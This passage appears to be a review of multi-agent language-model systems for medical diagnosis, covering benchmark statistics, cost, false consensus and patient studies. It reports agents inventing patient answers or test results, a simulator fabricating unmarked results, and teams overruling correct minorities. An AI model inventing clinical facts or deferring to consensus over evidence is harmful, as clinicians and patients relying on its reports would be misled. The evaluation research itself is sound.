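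Kim and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, which are starting values for the random choices in a program. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging three runs reduces that variation. If every run used the same 50 questions, averaging cannot correct for an unusually easy or hard set. Kim and colleagues do not state whether the questions changed between runs. If the questions did change, the three runs covered up to 150 of them, and the standard error of the difference on MedQA falls to about 4.0 points, still too large to make a 4.8-point lead convincing. In their slides, they call for experiments with more seeds.

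Some published averages also don't fit the stated design of three runs with 50 questions each. Each run's score must be a multiple of 2%, so the average could be 70.7% or 71.3%, but not the 70.9% reported for JAMA. Some runs may have used a different number of questions or left out unusable answers.

The reported results differ considerably between the two versions of the paper. On PubMedQA, Kim and colleagues first reported 94.0% for MDAgents with GPT-4, and later 75.0%. The best group method on that benchmark changed much less, rising from 77.1% to 79.7%. On MedQA, MDAgents fell from 95.0% to 88.7%. The instructions for rating complexity also changed between the versions, so chance may not be the only cause of these differences.

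The ten benchmarks together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. MDAgents averaged 72.0% across them, compared with 64.7% for a majority vote among several agents, the best other method tested on all ten. With 500 questions in total, that lead is about 2.6 times its standard error, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain it. Part of the lead comes from the majority vote's poor result on PMC-VQA, where it scored 36.8% on four-option questions. The developers of MDAgents also chose the settings for the competing methods, and a larger sample would not remove any bias from those choices.

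Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 questions per benchmark, mostly using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. MDAgents again came first on seven of the ten benchmarks, with PubMedQA and MedVidQA replacing Path-VQA and DDXPlus among its wins. Three of the seven wins were by one percentage point, or a single question.

The paper's most convincing result comes from running the entire MedQA test, also with GPT-4o mini. MDAgents scored 83.6%, compared with 77.2% for self-consistency and 80.2% for Reconcile, the best of the other group methods. If the run covered all 1,273 questions in the English test, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and the 6.4-point lead over self-consistency is very unlikely to be chance. The 3.4-point lead over Reconcile is less certain, at a little over twice its standard error. The system's own developers ran these tests, using one exam and one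 small model, although other groups have since re-tested MDAgents.

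## Does a team of models diagnose better than one model?

In the most direct comparison on exam questions, a single model that reasoned step by step and answered several times beat every team in the test. Kim and colleagues had found the opposite when they tested their own system, MDAgents, with GPT-4. Teams have also done better than single models on some image questions, on long data-analysis tasks and in writing full clinical reports, but few of these comparisons gave the single model as much computing power as the team.

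### The same model alone and in a team

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared one model with teams of copies of it on the same questions. The model was DeepSeek-V3 for text and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max for images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 200 multiple-choice questions from each collection. VQA-RAD contains questions about radiology images. In MedAgents and ColaCare, specialist agents analyse the case separately, a coordinator combines their views, and the specialists review the result until they agree or run out of rounds.

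| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompt | 77.5 | 80.6 | 67.5 |
| One model, self-consistency | 77.7 | 81.2 | 67.5 |
| One model, step-by-step reasoning | 87.3 | 83.3 | 69.0 |
| One model, reasoning and self-consistency | 89.9 | 83.4 | 69.6 |
| MDAgents | 78.8 | 77.2 | 67.9 |
| ColaCare | 84.7 | 83.5 | 74.1 |
| MedAgents | 85.3 | 83.9 | 77.1 |

On MedQA, MDAgents scored 1.3 points higher than a single model with a plain prompt, a difference of two to three questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised the single model's score by 9.8 points. With both step-by-step reasoning and self-consistency, the single model scored 11.1 points higher than MDAgents. The standard error of that gap is about 3.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

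Self-consistency added 0.2 points to the plain prompt and 2.6 points to step-by-step reasoning. Most of the single model's improvement therefore came from writing out its reasoning. Researchers who compare a team only with a plain prompt may credit the discussion with a gain that reasoning alone would have produced.

*MedMASLab* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten group methods on 11 benchmarks, using small models that handle both text and images. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single model with a plain prompt averaged 54.1%, and the groups averaged between 53.2% and 57.3%. MDAgents averaged 56.8%, but most of its advantage came from image and video tasks. On MedQA it scored 52.3%, slightly below the single model's 52.8%. The main comparison did not include a single model reasoning step by step, so the groups' gains may be smaller against a stronger baseline.

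Teams also have more ways to fail. ReConcile, in which agents vote after reading one another's answers, requires every agent to reply in a fixed format. Formatting errors ruined 75% of MedQA answers with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but fewer than 1% with the 7-billion-parameter version. Adding specialist roles or more agents did not reliably raise accuracy, and the roles greatly increased the amount of text the models had to process.

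### Where teams did better

MedAgents beat the best single-model method on the multiple-choice radiology questions by 7.5 points. When the models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, MedAgents scored 43.0 out of 100 and the plain prompt scored 46.4. M³AE, an older image model trained for this kind of question, got 89.1% of the multiple-choice questions right, 12 points more than MedAgents. A hospital that needs answers about scans would gain more from a suitable image model than from a discussion among models.

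Teams had a clearer advantage in data analysis. Zhu and colleagues wrote 100 tasks based on hospital records, 25 of which involved building a prediction model, such as one that predicts which patients will die. The single model solved about 1 of those 25. Two of the teams, SmolAgents and OpenManus, solved about 7 each, and a third, Owl, solved 2.

The two better teams also left fewer tasks unfinished. But the teams could run their Python code and see the errors, while the single model only wrote the code. The experiment therefore shows that being able to run and correct a program helps, without showing that this requires several agents.

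A single stronger model can also do better than a team. At predicting deaths in hospital directly from patient records, DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 76.9 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. ColaCare, a team using the same model, scored 82.9, but GPT-4o alone scored 86.0. AdaCare, a conventional program trained on such records, scored 94.3.

### Why equal cost matters

A team uses many more model calls than a single answer requires, and extra calls can improve accuracy without any discussion. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gets it right on 60% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the majority of nine will be right 73% of the time. MDAgents made about nine calls per question in Kim and colleagues' tests, so a fair comparison would give the single model nine attempts. In this example, the team would have to beat 73%, not 60%, to show that discussion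 helps.

Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts does not always help. If the model is right on only 40% of attempts, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time, because voting makes the model's most common answer even more common. Models that discuss such questions well could do better by finding the mistake. This is the main theoretical argument for a team, and researchers can test it only by comparing discussion with voting using the same amount of computation.

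Counting calls is not enough, because agents in a discussion also have to read one another's messages. Suppose *n* agents each write one message per round for *r* rounds, and read every message from earlier rounds:

messages written = n × r

messages read = n² × r × (r − 1) / 2

Three agents talking for three rounds write 9 messages and read 27, while five agents write 15 and read 75. The number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, is a fairer measure of the computation used.

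*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost by running Meta's Llama-4 both alone and inside OpenManus. OpenManus is a general-purpose agent system that can search the web, run code and edit files, so it has little in common with a panel of medical specialists. The table shows the most accurate version of OpenManus on each text test. AgentClinic simulates consultations, while the other two tests consist of difficult written questions.

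| Test | Llama-4 alone (%) | OpenManus (%) | Tokens, alone | Tokens, OpenManus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 51.4 | 60.3 | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | 21.0 | 28.0 | 14,885 | 184,227 |
| MedAgentsBench | 23.2 | 30.3 | 276 | 29,150 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine | 5.0 | 8.6 | 1,061 | 14,837 |

OpenManus gained 3.6 to 8.9 points but used 11 to 106 times as many tokens. Only the gain on MedAgentsBench, which had 862 questions, was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 alone scored 28.8% on that test using 274 tokens per question, which was not significantly different from OpenManus's score. The gains may also come from web searches, which the best version made 2,049 times in 214 exam cases.

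In 205 of those 214 consultations, the same version invented an answer that the patient had not given or a test result that it had not received. A filter stopped most of these inventions from reaching the conversation as facts, but the rest affected the diagnosis in 77 consultations. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the affected consultations and the others. Even so, an invented blood result could mislead a doctor who read the transcript.

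### The evidence in favour of teams

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) found improvements in diagnosis and other areas. They tested eight models on 190 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, each with a complete description of the patient. For each case, a model chose up to five specialist roles, named one as primary, and wrote a separate opinion in each role. It then combined the opinions into a report and reviewed it in those roles for up to five rounds.

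One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded all the results, including its own, on a scale from 0 to 3. The table compares the scores for the primary specialist's opinion and the team's report on the five criteria that applied to both, averaged over the eight models.

| Criterion | Primary specialist | Team's report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the right priorities | 2.31 | 2.83 | 0.52 |
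| Agreement with the facts of the case | 2.02 | 2.39 | 0.38 |
| Coherent reasoning | 2.46 | 2.82 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the clinical conclusion | 1.27 | 1.38 | 0.11 |
| Safety | 2.02 | 2.13 | 0.10 |

The team's report was better on every criterion on average, with most of the improvement in how it organised the case. The score for the clinical conclusion, which includes whether the diagnosis was right, improved much less. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that score fell from 1.88 to 1.69 after the discussion, although its safety score rose from 2.48 to 2.94. The grader was least reliable on the conclusion, where its marks differed from the physicians' by an average of 1.67 points on the three-point scale, so neither the small average gain nor the fall for GPT-5.6 Sol is firm evidence about diagnosis.

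Bokov and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' results as a reason to control for the amount of computation, but did not do so in their own comparison. The full process used an average of 107,000 to 133,000 tokens per case, depending on the report format, and the primary specialist's opinion was only one part of it. A single model might also have improved its opinion by checking and rewriting it several times. More discussion did not bring better results. Reports accepted in the first round scored 2.53 on average, while those that took at least three rounds scored 2.44, and the grader did not rate those cases as noticeably more complex.

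Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Agents*, report that their system diagnosed more accurately than single models and other teams of models. They also tested it with different underlying models. In the system, a coordinating agent keeps a list of the evidence and the possible diagnoses. At each step it can call a specialist, look up guidelines or similar cases, return to an earlier step, or finish. If it finds an important fact missing, it goes back to the case record to look for it.

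To choose a step, the coordinator tries out several possibilities and estimates how useful each would be:

reward = α × (reduction in missing evidence) + β × (increase in confidence) − γ × (1 if neither improves, otherwise 0)

The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part, and a negative change in evidence or confidence counts as zero. The rule encourages the system to look for missing facts, which may never happen in a fixed discussion. But it also rewards growing confidence in a wrong diagnosis. A finding that rightly lowers confidence in the leading diagnosis adds no reward for doing so, and the system may even penalise it.

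This search uses many more model calls than a single answer, and the reward does not account for the extra computation. Neither the abstract nor the list of contributions mentions a comparison using equal computation. The reported gains are therefore evidence for the complete system, including its search and stored medical knowledge, but do not show how much the team itself adds.

### How a team reaches a false consensus

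Agents can agree because they have checked the evidence or because they have copied one another. A group with the same lead author as *MedAgentBoard* tried to tell these apart. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, describe the method, called MedAgentAudit:

1. The researchers collected 3,600 records of team discussions. A language model suggested types of failure in 720 of them, and two clinical experts reduced the suggestions to ten types.
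2. Two clinical experts labelled another 360 discussions independently, without finding any new types.
3. An automatic auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked for these failures during 14,400 further attempts to answer a question. It read the discussion at fixed points but did not influence it.

The 14,400 attempts came from six team systems, including MDAgents, MedAgents and ColaCare. Each system answered 100 questions from each of six collections, once with each of four models. The table shows how often the auditor found some of the failures, as a percentage of the cases it checked for each one.

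| Failure | Cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence | 98.42 |
| An agent gave no real specialist reasoning | 42.73 |
| The team trusted an agent's role instead of checking its claim | 28.76 |
| The team contradicted itself between rounds | 18.53 |
| An agent stated a fact or image finding that the case did not support | 16.63 |
| The team ignored contradictory reasons for the same answer | 5.48 |
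| The team overruled a correct minority | 5.11 |

In one VQA-RAD case, the agent playing a radiologist correctly noticed that the patient's ventricles, which are fluid-filled chambers, were enlarged. Two other agents thought they were normal, and the final answer followed the majority. In another case, about a pelvic CT scan, the team followed the agent labelled as a radiologist over two other agents. In both cases the team should have settled the disagreement by looking at the image again.

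Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. On one cancer staging question, three specialist agents all chose option E but used conflicting rules about the lymph nodes. The coordinator treated the conflict as a difference in wording. A doctor who saw only the unanimous answer would not know that at least some of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

A single repetition anywhere in a discussion counted toward the 98.42%, and an agent may repeat a correct view, so the figure sounds worse than it is. The 5.11% is more serious than it looks, because a team can overrule a correct minority only if it has one. That rate rose to 17–19% when the disagreement lasted into the second or third round. The extra rounds did not necessarily cause the increase, since harder cases are more likely to last that long.

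The auditor made mistakes too. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures it reported and 200 cases where it had found none. They rejected 48 of the reported failures, or 24%, and found 6 it had missed. If these error rates applied equally to every type of failure, the true rate of undue trust in an agent's role would still be about 24%, compared with the reported 28.76%.

The teams were more accurate than a single model with a plain prompt for some combinations of model and question set, but often less accurate when the model was already strong. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing doctors the votes, the minority's reasons and any unresolved conflicts alongside the answer.

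### Silent agreement and an agent that dissents

Sometimes the agents hardly discuss the case. *Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls this silent agreement. On difficult MedQA questions, MedAgents reached an answer without meaningful discussion 64% of the time and MDAgents 61%. On difficult PubMedQA questions, the figures were 89% for MedAgents and 61% for MDAgents.

It is less clear whether silence causes mistakes. For MedAgents on MedQA, silence was slightly less common among wrong answers (61.9%) than among all answers. For MDAgents, it was somewhat more common among wrong answers (68.1%) than among all answers (61%). Wang and colleagues report a significant link between silence and errors for both systems, but agents may stay silent because they share a mistaken belief. In that case, making them talk would help only if one of them raised a new argument.

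The researchers therefore added an agent, called the Catfish Agent, whose job is to disagree. It looks for weak reasoning and overlooked diagnoses, and challenges the group more strongly when the other agents agree quickly. On harder cases, it has more freedom to choose its own medical role. In one example, a team proposed changing a kidney patient's diuretic. The dissenting agent, acting as a kidney specialist, pointed out that the plan did not address her high blood pressure, and the final decision was to add a drug for it.

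With GPT-4o, the dissenting agent raised accuracy on difficult MedQA questions from 36% to 50%. Among questions of moderate complexity, silent agreement fell from 21 of 34 to 6 of 35. Accuracy was only 45% when the agent did not adjust its tone, so part of the benefit came from how it spoke.

This is some of the best evidence that a team does better than a single model that answers several times. Across nine collections of difficult questions, the team with the dissenting agent averaged 32.8% with GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning with self-consistency averaged 25.3%, a plain prompt 18.0% and ordinary MDAgents 16.1%. However, the comparison did not control for cost, and nearly half of the lead over self-consistency came from PubMedQA.

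The choice of questions may also have favoured the dissenting agent. These collections include only questions that fewer than half of a group of models had answered correctly. When a model's first answer is usually wrong, an agent that persuades it to reconsider can do little harm. On ordinary questions, where the first answer is usually right, the same agent could talk the team out of a correct diagnosis. A fair test would count how many right answers the agent changes to wrong ones, as well as how many wrong answers it corrects.

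### When a team is worth its cost

The cost of a team is easier to judge per additional correct diagnosis:

extra cost per correct diagnosis = (team's cost − single model's cost) / gain in accuracy

In Liu and colleagues' exam-based consultations, OpenManus used 154,381 more tokens per case and gained 8.9 percentage points in accuracy. If that gain is real, each additional correct diagnosis took about 1.7 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is less than $2, which is small compared with the harm of a missed disease. Price alone is therefore a poor reason to reject a team. The waiting time may matter more in an emergency, and a stronger model or repeated answers might achieve more for the same money.

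A team is most likely to be worth using when its members bring in different evidence or can check one another's work against something outside the conversation. In AI Hospital, each doctor model interviewed the patient separately, and together they found test results that one interview had missed. In the data-analysis tasks, the teams could run their programs to see whether they worked. A team may also be useful for complex written reports. Bokov and colleagues found that teams' reports were better organised and had fewer factual errors.

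When a written question already contains all the facts, it is better to start with one strong model that reasons step by step, and to run it several times if the budget allows. A team should replace it only after beating it on similar cases at the same cost. If the model's attempts disagree, a discussion among several models may be worth trying, but if a test result is missing, the model should order the test.

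## How do consultation simulators and decision teams compare, and can they be combined?

Researchers call both AI Hospital and MDAgents "multi-agent" systems, but they have different purposes. AI Hospital is mainly a test environment, in which agents play the patient, the laboratory and the grader for the model being tested. MDAgents is a method for answering questions, and its agents play colleagues who all read the same case.

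| | AI Hospital | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A patient's opening complaint | A written question that already contains the relevant facts |
| Who holds hidden facts | The simulated patient and the test-results agent | Nobody |
| Can the doctor ask questions? | Yes, and it can request tests | No, the agents can question only one another |
| Basis of the score | Symptoms, examinations, diagnosis, reasons and treatment | The final answer |
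| Typical failure | The doctor model omits a necessary test | The agents agree without checking the evidence |
| Cost | At least two model calls per turn, plus grading | About nine model calls per question |

A team like MDAgents could play the doctor in AI Hospital if it could question the patient. Fan and colleagues' dispute-resolution procedure came close, because each doctor model interviewed the patient before the team compared findings.

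### What discussion can and cannot recover

In an invented case, a 34-year-old woman has had fever, headache and aching muscles for three days. She has malaria and, according to her script, came home from Ghana two weeks ago. The doctor model asks about cough, sore throat, rash and sick relatives, and she says no to each. It never asks about travel, and she doesn't mention the trip.

A team of specialist agents that receives the transcript can debate influenza and other viral infections for many rounds, and one of them might point out that nobody took a travel history. But the team cannot find out where the patient has been unless someone asks her.

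Suppose instead that the doctor model does ask about travel, learns that she went to Ghana and took malaria tablets, and dismisses malaria because of the tablets. Discussion may help, because an infectious-disease agent can object that the tablets reduce the risk without removing it, and that she needs a blood test at once. The travel history is already in the transcript, so the team only has to interpret it correctly. But if all the agents share the mistaken belief about the tablets, they will probably wrongly agree to dismiss malaria.

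*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called Decision2Care on the records of emergency patients. When the researchers withheld the results for lipase and amylase, two enzymes that rise when the pancreas is inflamed, accuracy on patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Withholding the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference.

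### How SDBench works

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is a decision team that gathers its own evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench). The benchmark turns 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into step-by-step consultations.

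In SDBench, the doctor model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. One model, the Gatekeeper, acts as both the simulated patient and the test-results agent. It refuses vague orders such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. It also answers in clinical language, so SDBench doesn't test whether a doctor model can understand a confused or frightened patient.

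The Gatekeeper has the complete case file, including the diagnosis, so it could reveal the answer. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

In early trials, the Gatekeeper returned "not available" when the original case didn't include a requested test. Nori and colleagues noticed that this reply gave the doctor model a clue that it was pursuing the wrong line of investigation. The Gatekeeper now generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. This removes the clue but may create another bias, because the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and its invented results may point to the disease more clearly than real ones would.

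OpenAI's o3 scores each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and only a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the diagnosis lacks some detail but treatment would stay largely the same. This standard is stricter than the one used in Ravenda and colleagues' main results. Physicians checked 112 of o3's verdicts and disagreed with five, four of which were too strict.

### How SDBench prices a consultation

SDBench also estimates what each consultation would cost. A visit to a physician costs $300, no matter how many questions the doctor model asks or physical findings it requests. Ordering a test ends the visit, so any later questions count as part of a new visit.

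A language model matches each test to its American billing code, and the program looks up the code's price in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This works for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimates the price of the others.

Suppose the doctor model asks the woman with fever ten questions, orders a malaria test at an assumed price of $50, and then asks three more questions. This would cost $650, for two $300 visits and one test. An interview of forty questions with no tests would cost $300. These prices encourage a doctor model to ask questions before ordering tests, but they barely account for the patient's time. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the prices also leave out discomfort, the risk of invasive tests and delays in getting results.

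### How the MAI-DxO panel decides what to do next

A single language model plays all five members of the panel:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates them after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** selects up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it.
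- **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel diagnoses if its certainty is above a threshold. Otherwise it agrees to ask questions or order tests, then starts another round with the new findings. In the version with a budget, a separate model call estimates the price of the proposed tests and the total so far, and the panel can then cancel some of the tests.

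MedClarify calculates a score for each possible question, but MAI-DxO relies on the model to estimate what a question or test would add. MAI-DxO's short list of diagnoses could also be a weakness. If a rare but deadly disease is fourth on the list, the panel may not test for it unless Dr. Challenger brings it up.

Nori and colleagues describe a case that, like the travel history example, depended on asking the right question. A patient had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Working alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported this, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795.

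### The comparison with physicians

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the panel was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, gives the figures. On the 304 journal cases, the panel diagnosed about 83% correctly, while physicians diagnosed about 36% correctly with reference materials and 22% without. On 325 more typical cases from emergency patients, the panel scored about 80% and physicians 47%.

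The physicians were mostly general practitioners and general internists, and worked alone. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the reference materials included textbooks and internet searches. It also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. The results therefore compare the panel with a generalist working alone, not with a hospital.

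The physicians' task in the 2025 study was artificial. They typed their questions to the Gatekeeper and could not use search engines, language models or other outside resources. The 21 physicians, from the United States and Britain, had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked on the 56 newest cases, completing about 36 each and averaging 11.8 minutes per case. Their diagnoses were correct 19.9% of the time, and the best physician reached 41%.

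Physicians' scores also depend heavily on which cases they are given. The emergency cases in SDBench come from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. Bao and colleagues cite another test based on MIMIC-IV, in which four physicians diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions correctly. That test covered only seven diseases, including appendicitis and pneumonia, which may explain much of the difference from the 47% in SDBench.

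Information recorded after patients arrived may have helped everyone on the emergency cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the records for these cases as closer in form to discharge summaries on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*. Zhu, Li and Mao's audit found that models diagnosed more accurately from such summaries than from arrival records.

### Did the panel beat its own model?

The panel diagnosed somewhat more accurately than the same model working alone, and its consultations cost much less. The table shows both versions of the test on the 304 journal cases.

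| Arrangement | Correct (%) | Cost per case ($) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone (2025) | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| o3 panel | 81.9 | 4,735 |
| o3 panel with a budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5 | 7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone (2026) | 78.9 | 8,409 |
| GPT-5 panel | 83.2 | 5,430 |
| Panel with a budget (2026) | 80.9 | 2,241 |

The GPT-5 panel solved 13 more cases than GPT-5 alone, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Whether this could be chance depends on how often their results differed. If the panel solved 23 cases that GPT-5 alone missed, and missed 10 that GPT-5 alone solved, the gain would be unlikely to be chance. If those numbers were 38 and 25, chance could easily explain it. For o3, the panel's gain of 3.3 points was not statistically significant, although the gain from combining several panels was.

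Most of the panel's lead over physicians came from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone was about 43 points ahead of the physicians who had reference materials, and the panel was 47 points ahead.

The saving is clearer, since the GPT-5 panel's consultations cost 35% less than those of GPT-5 alone. They still cost more than those of the physicians with reference materials, which averaged $4,725. When the panel was given a budget, its cost fell to less than half of the physicians'.

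It is less clear that the saving required a panel. In the 2025 study, the single model was given brief instructions to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost, while the panel had a member whose only job was to save money. A fairer comparison would give one model the panel's advice in a single prompt, telling it to keep a list of rival diagnoses, look for evidence against the favourite and avoid tests that add little. Running the models cost only about 15 cents per case, so price is no reason to reject the panel, but the extra computation could still account for some of its advantage.

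The developers refined the panel on 248 of the 304 cases and kept the 56 newest hidden until the design was final. The panel kept its advantage on those 56 cases, so the advantage is unlikely to have come only from fitting the design to cases the developers had seen.

The 2025 panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained more. Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel supplies habits that weaker models lack, such as keeping a list of possible diagnoses. The benefit may be smaller for GPT-5's successors.

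A single agent can also recover from a wrong first impression. One of Bao and colleagues' patients had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, Decision2Care gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder. It then ordered scans, and gave the correct diagnosis, a clot in the lung, a probability of 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a scan of the chest.

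At each step, Decision2Care's model assigns a probability to every available action, and a simple program carries out the most likely one, with no panel to debate the choice. It correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, in a median of 2.2 seconds. MIRA-v2, an agent that reasons in text, scored between 86.1% and 91.7% depending on its underlying model, but took more than 90 seconds. These scores are not comparable with MAI-DxO's 80%, because the test covered fewer diseases and Decision2Care started with the patient's history. They do show that an agent can choose tests well without a debate.

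### One model to interview and another to diagnose

Another way to combine the two designs is to have one model question the patient and another make the diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues' transcript-transfer experiment suggests that a hospital already using GPT-6 Luna would gain about nine points by having GLM 5.3 Flash conduct the interviews. A hospital already using GLM would gain only about two points by having Luna diagnose, and that gain could be due to chance.

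Long and colleagues tested the division of labour directly with REFINE, which did better when the small Qwen2.5-7B gathered the evidence than when GPT-5-mini filled every role. But GPT-5-mini also influenced the questions, because it repeatedly gave Qwen feedback on what was missing.

A useful system would let the diagnosing model send questions back to the interviewer. If the interviewer hands over its notes and stops, the diagnosing model, like MDAgents, cannot get more information from the patient. In the malaria case, it could propose an infection from abroad but could not ask about travel.

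The two models should also reach their diagnoses separately, or the second may simply adopt the first one's. In Marozzo and Liò's system for diagnosing machine faults, the part that conducts the interview reaches its diagnosis from the conversation alone, without access to the list of possible causes that another part maintains. The system changes the interviewer's diagnosis only if evidence in the conversation and a separate check both support the change. In medicine, a similar rule could stop a confident second model from overruling a correct diagnosis without evidence, but it would not help if both models missed the same disease.

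To measure how much a second model adds, researchers could have several models interview the same simulated patients, then have every model diagnose from every set of interviews, including its own. All the interviews should be in the same summary format. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a gain from the summary for a gain from the second model. In Long and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini improved its diagnoses just by summarising its own interview.

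## What do these simulations leave unknown about patient safety?

Simulated consultations cannot show whether real patients would be safe, because a wrong answer in a simulation harms nobody. With real patients, the outcome also depends on what they think to mention, whether they understand and follow the advice, and how the illness develops afterwards. Researchers have begun to test language models with people, and the results do not always match what would be expected from simulations.

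### Members of the public using a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, led from Oxford. Three groups could chat with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

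Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The participants did not have the illnesses described, so the study could measure bad decisions but not harm.

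When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did.

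The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition alone and at any point in a conversation with a participant.

| Model | Alone (%) | In conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Part of the loss occurred because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. The rest of the loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so people were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

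A doctor model that asks good questions could recover some of the missing symptoms, but that would not help a user who reads the right answer and then chooses another. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one reply correctly recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

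Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated users and ran 300 more conversations. The simulated users did considerably better than the people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong about the level of care.

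The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. A scenario with a simulated score 10 points higher had a human score only 2 to 3 points higher on average for choosing the level of care. The study found no relationship for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, and a moderate relationship is still possible. The models date from 2024, and simulated users with poor memory or little medical knowledge might have come closer to the human results. The study also tested ordinary chatbots rather than models instructed to interview a patient. Even so, it is direct evidence that a good score with simulated users may not carry over to people.

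### AMIE with actors and with patients

Google has tested its AMIE system with actors and with real patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios. For each scenario, a trained actor playing the patient had one text consultation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which.

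AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than those of the primary care physicians, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The two measures without a significant difference were recommending urgent care appropriately and not inventing information, which matter more for safety than most of the others. AMIE also diagnosed about equally well from the physicians' interviews and from its own, so its advantage came from interpreting the answers rather than asking better questions. The physicians were at some disadvantage because they rarely consult by text chat. Since the patients were actors, the study could not record any medical harm.

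*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with AMIE in 2025, up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. Of these, 98 attended the appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript. The study had no control group of patients who went to their appointment without using AMIE.

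A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient was at risk of harm, became seriously distressed or asked to end it. None of the 100 chats met these criteria. On three occasions, however, the supervisor spoke to the patient about something in the chat:

- to check for symptoms of a possible emergency, which the patient did not have
- to explain when to seek emergency care
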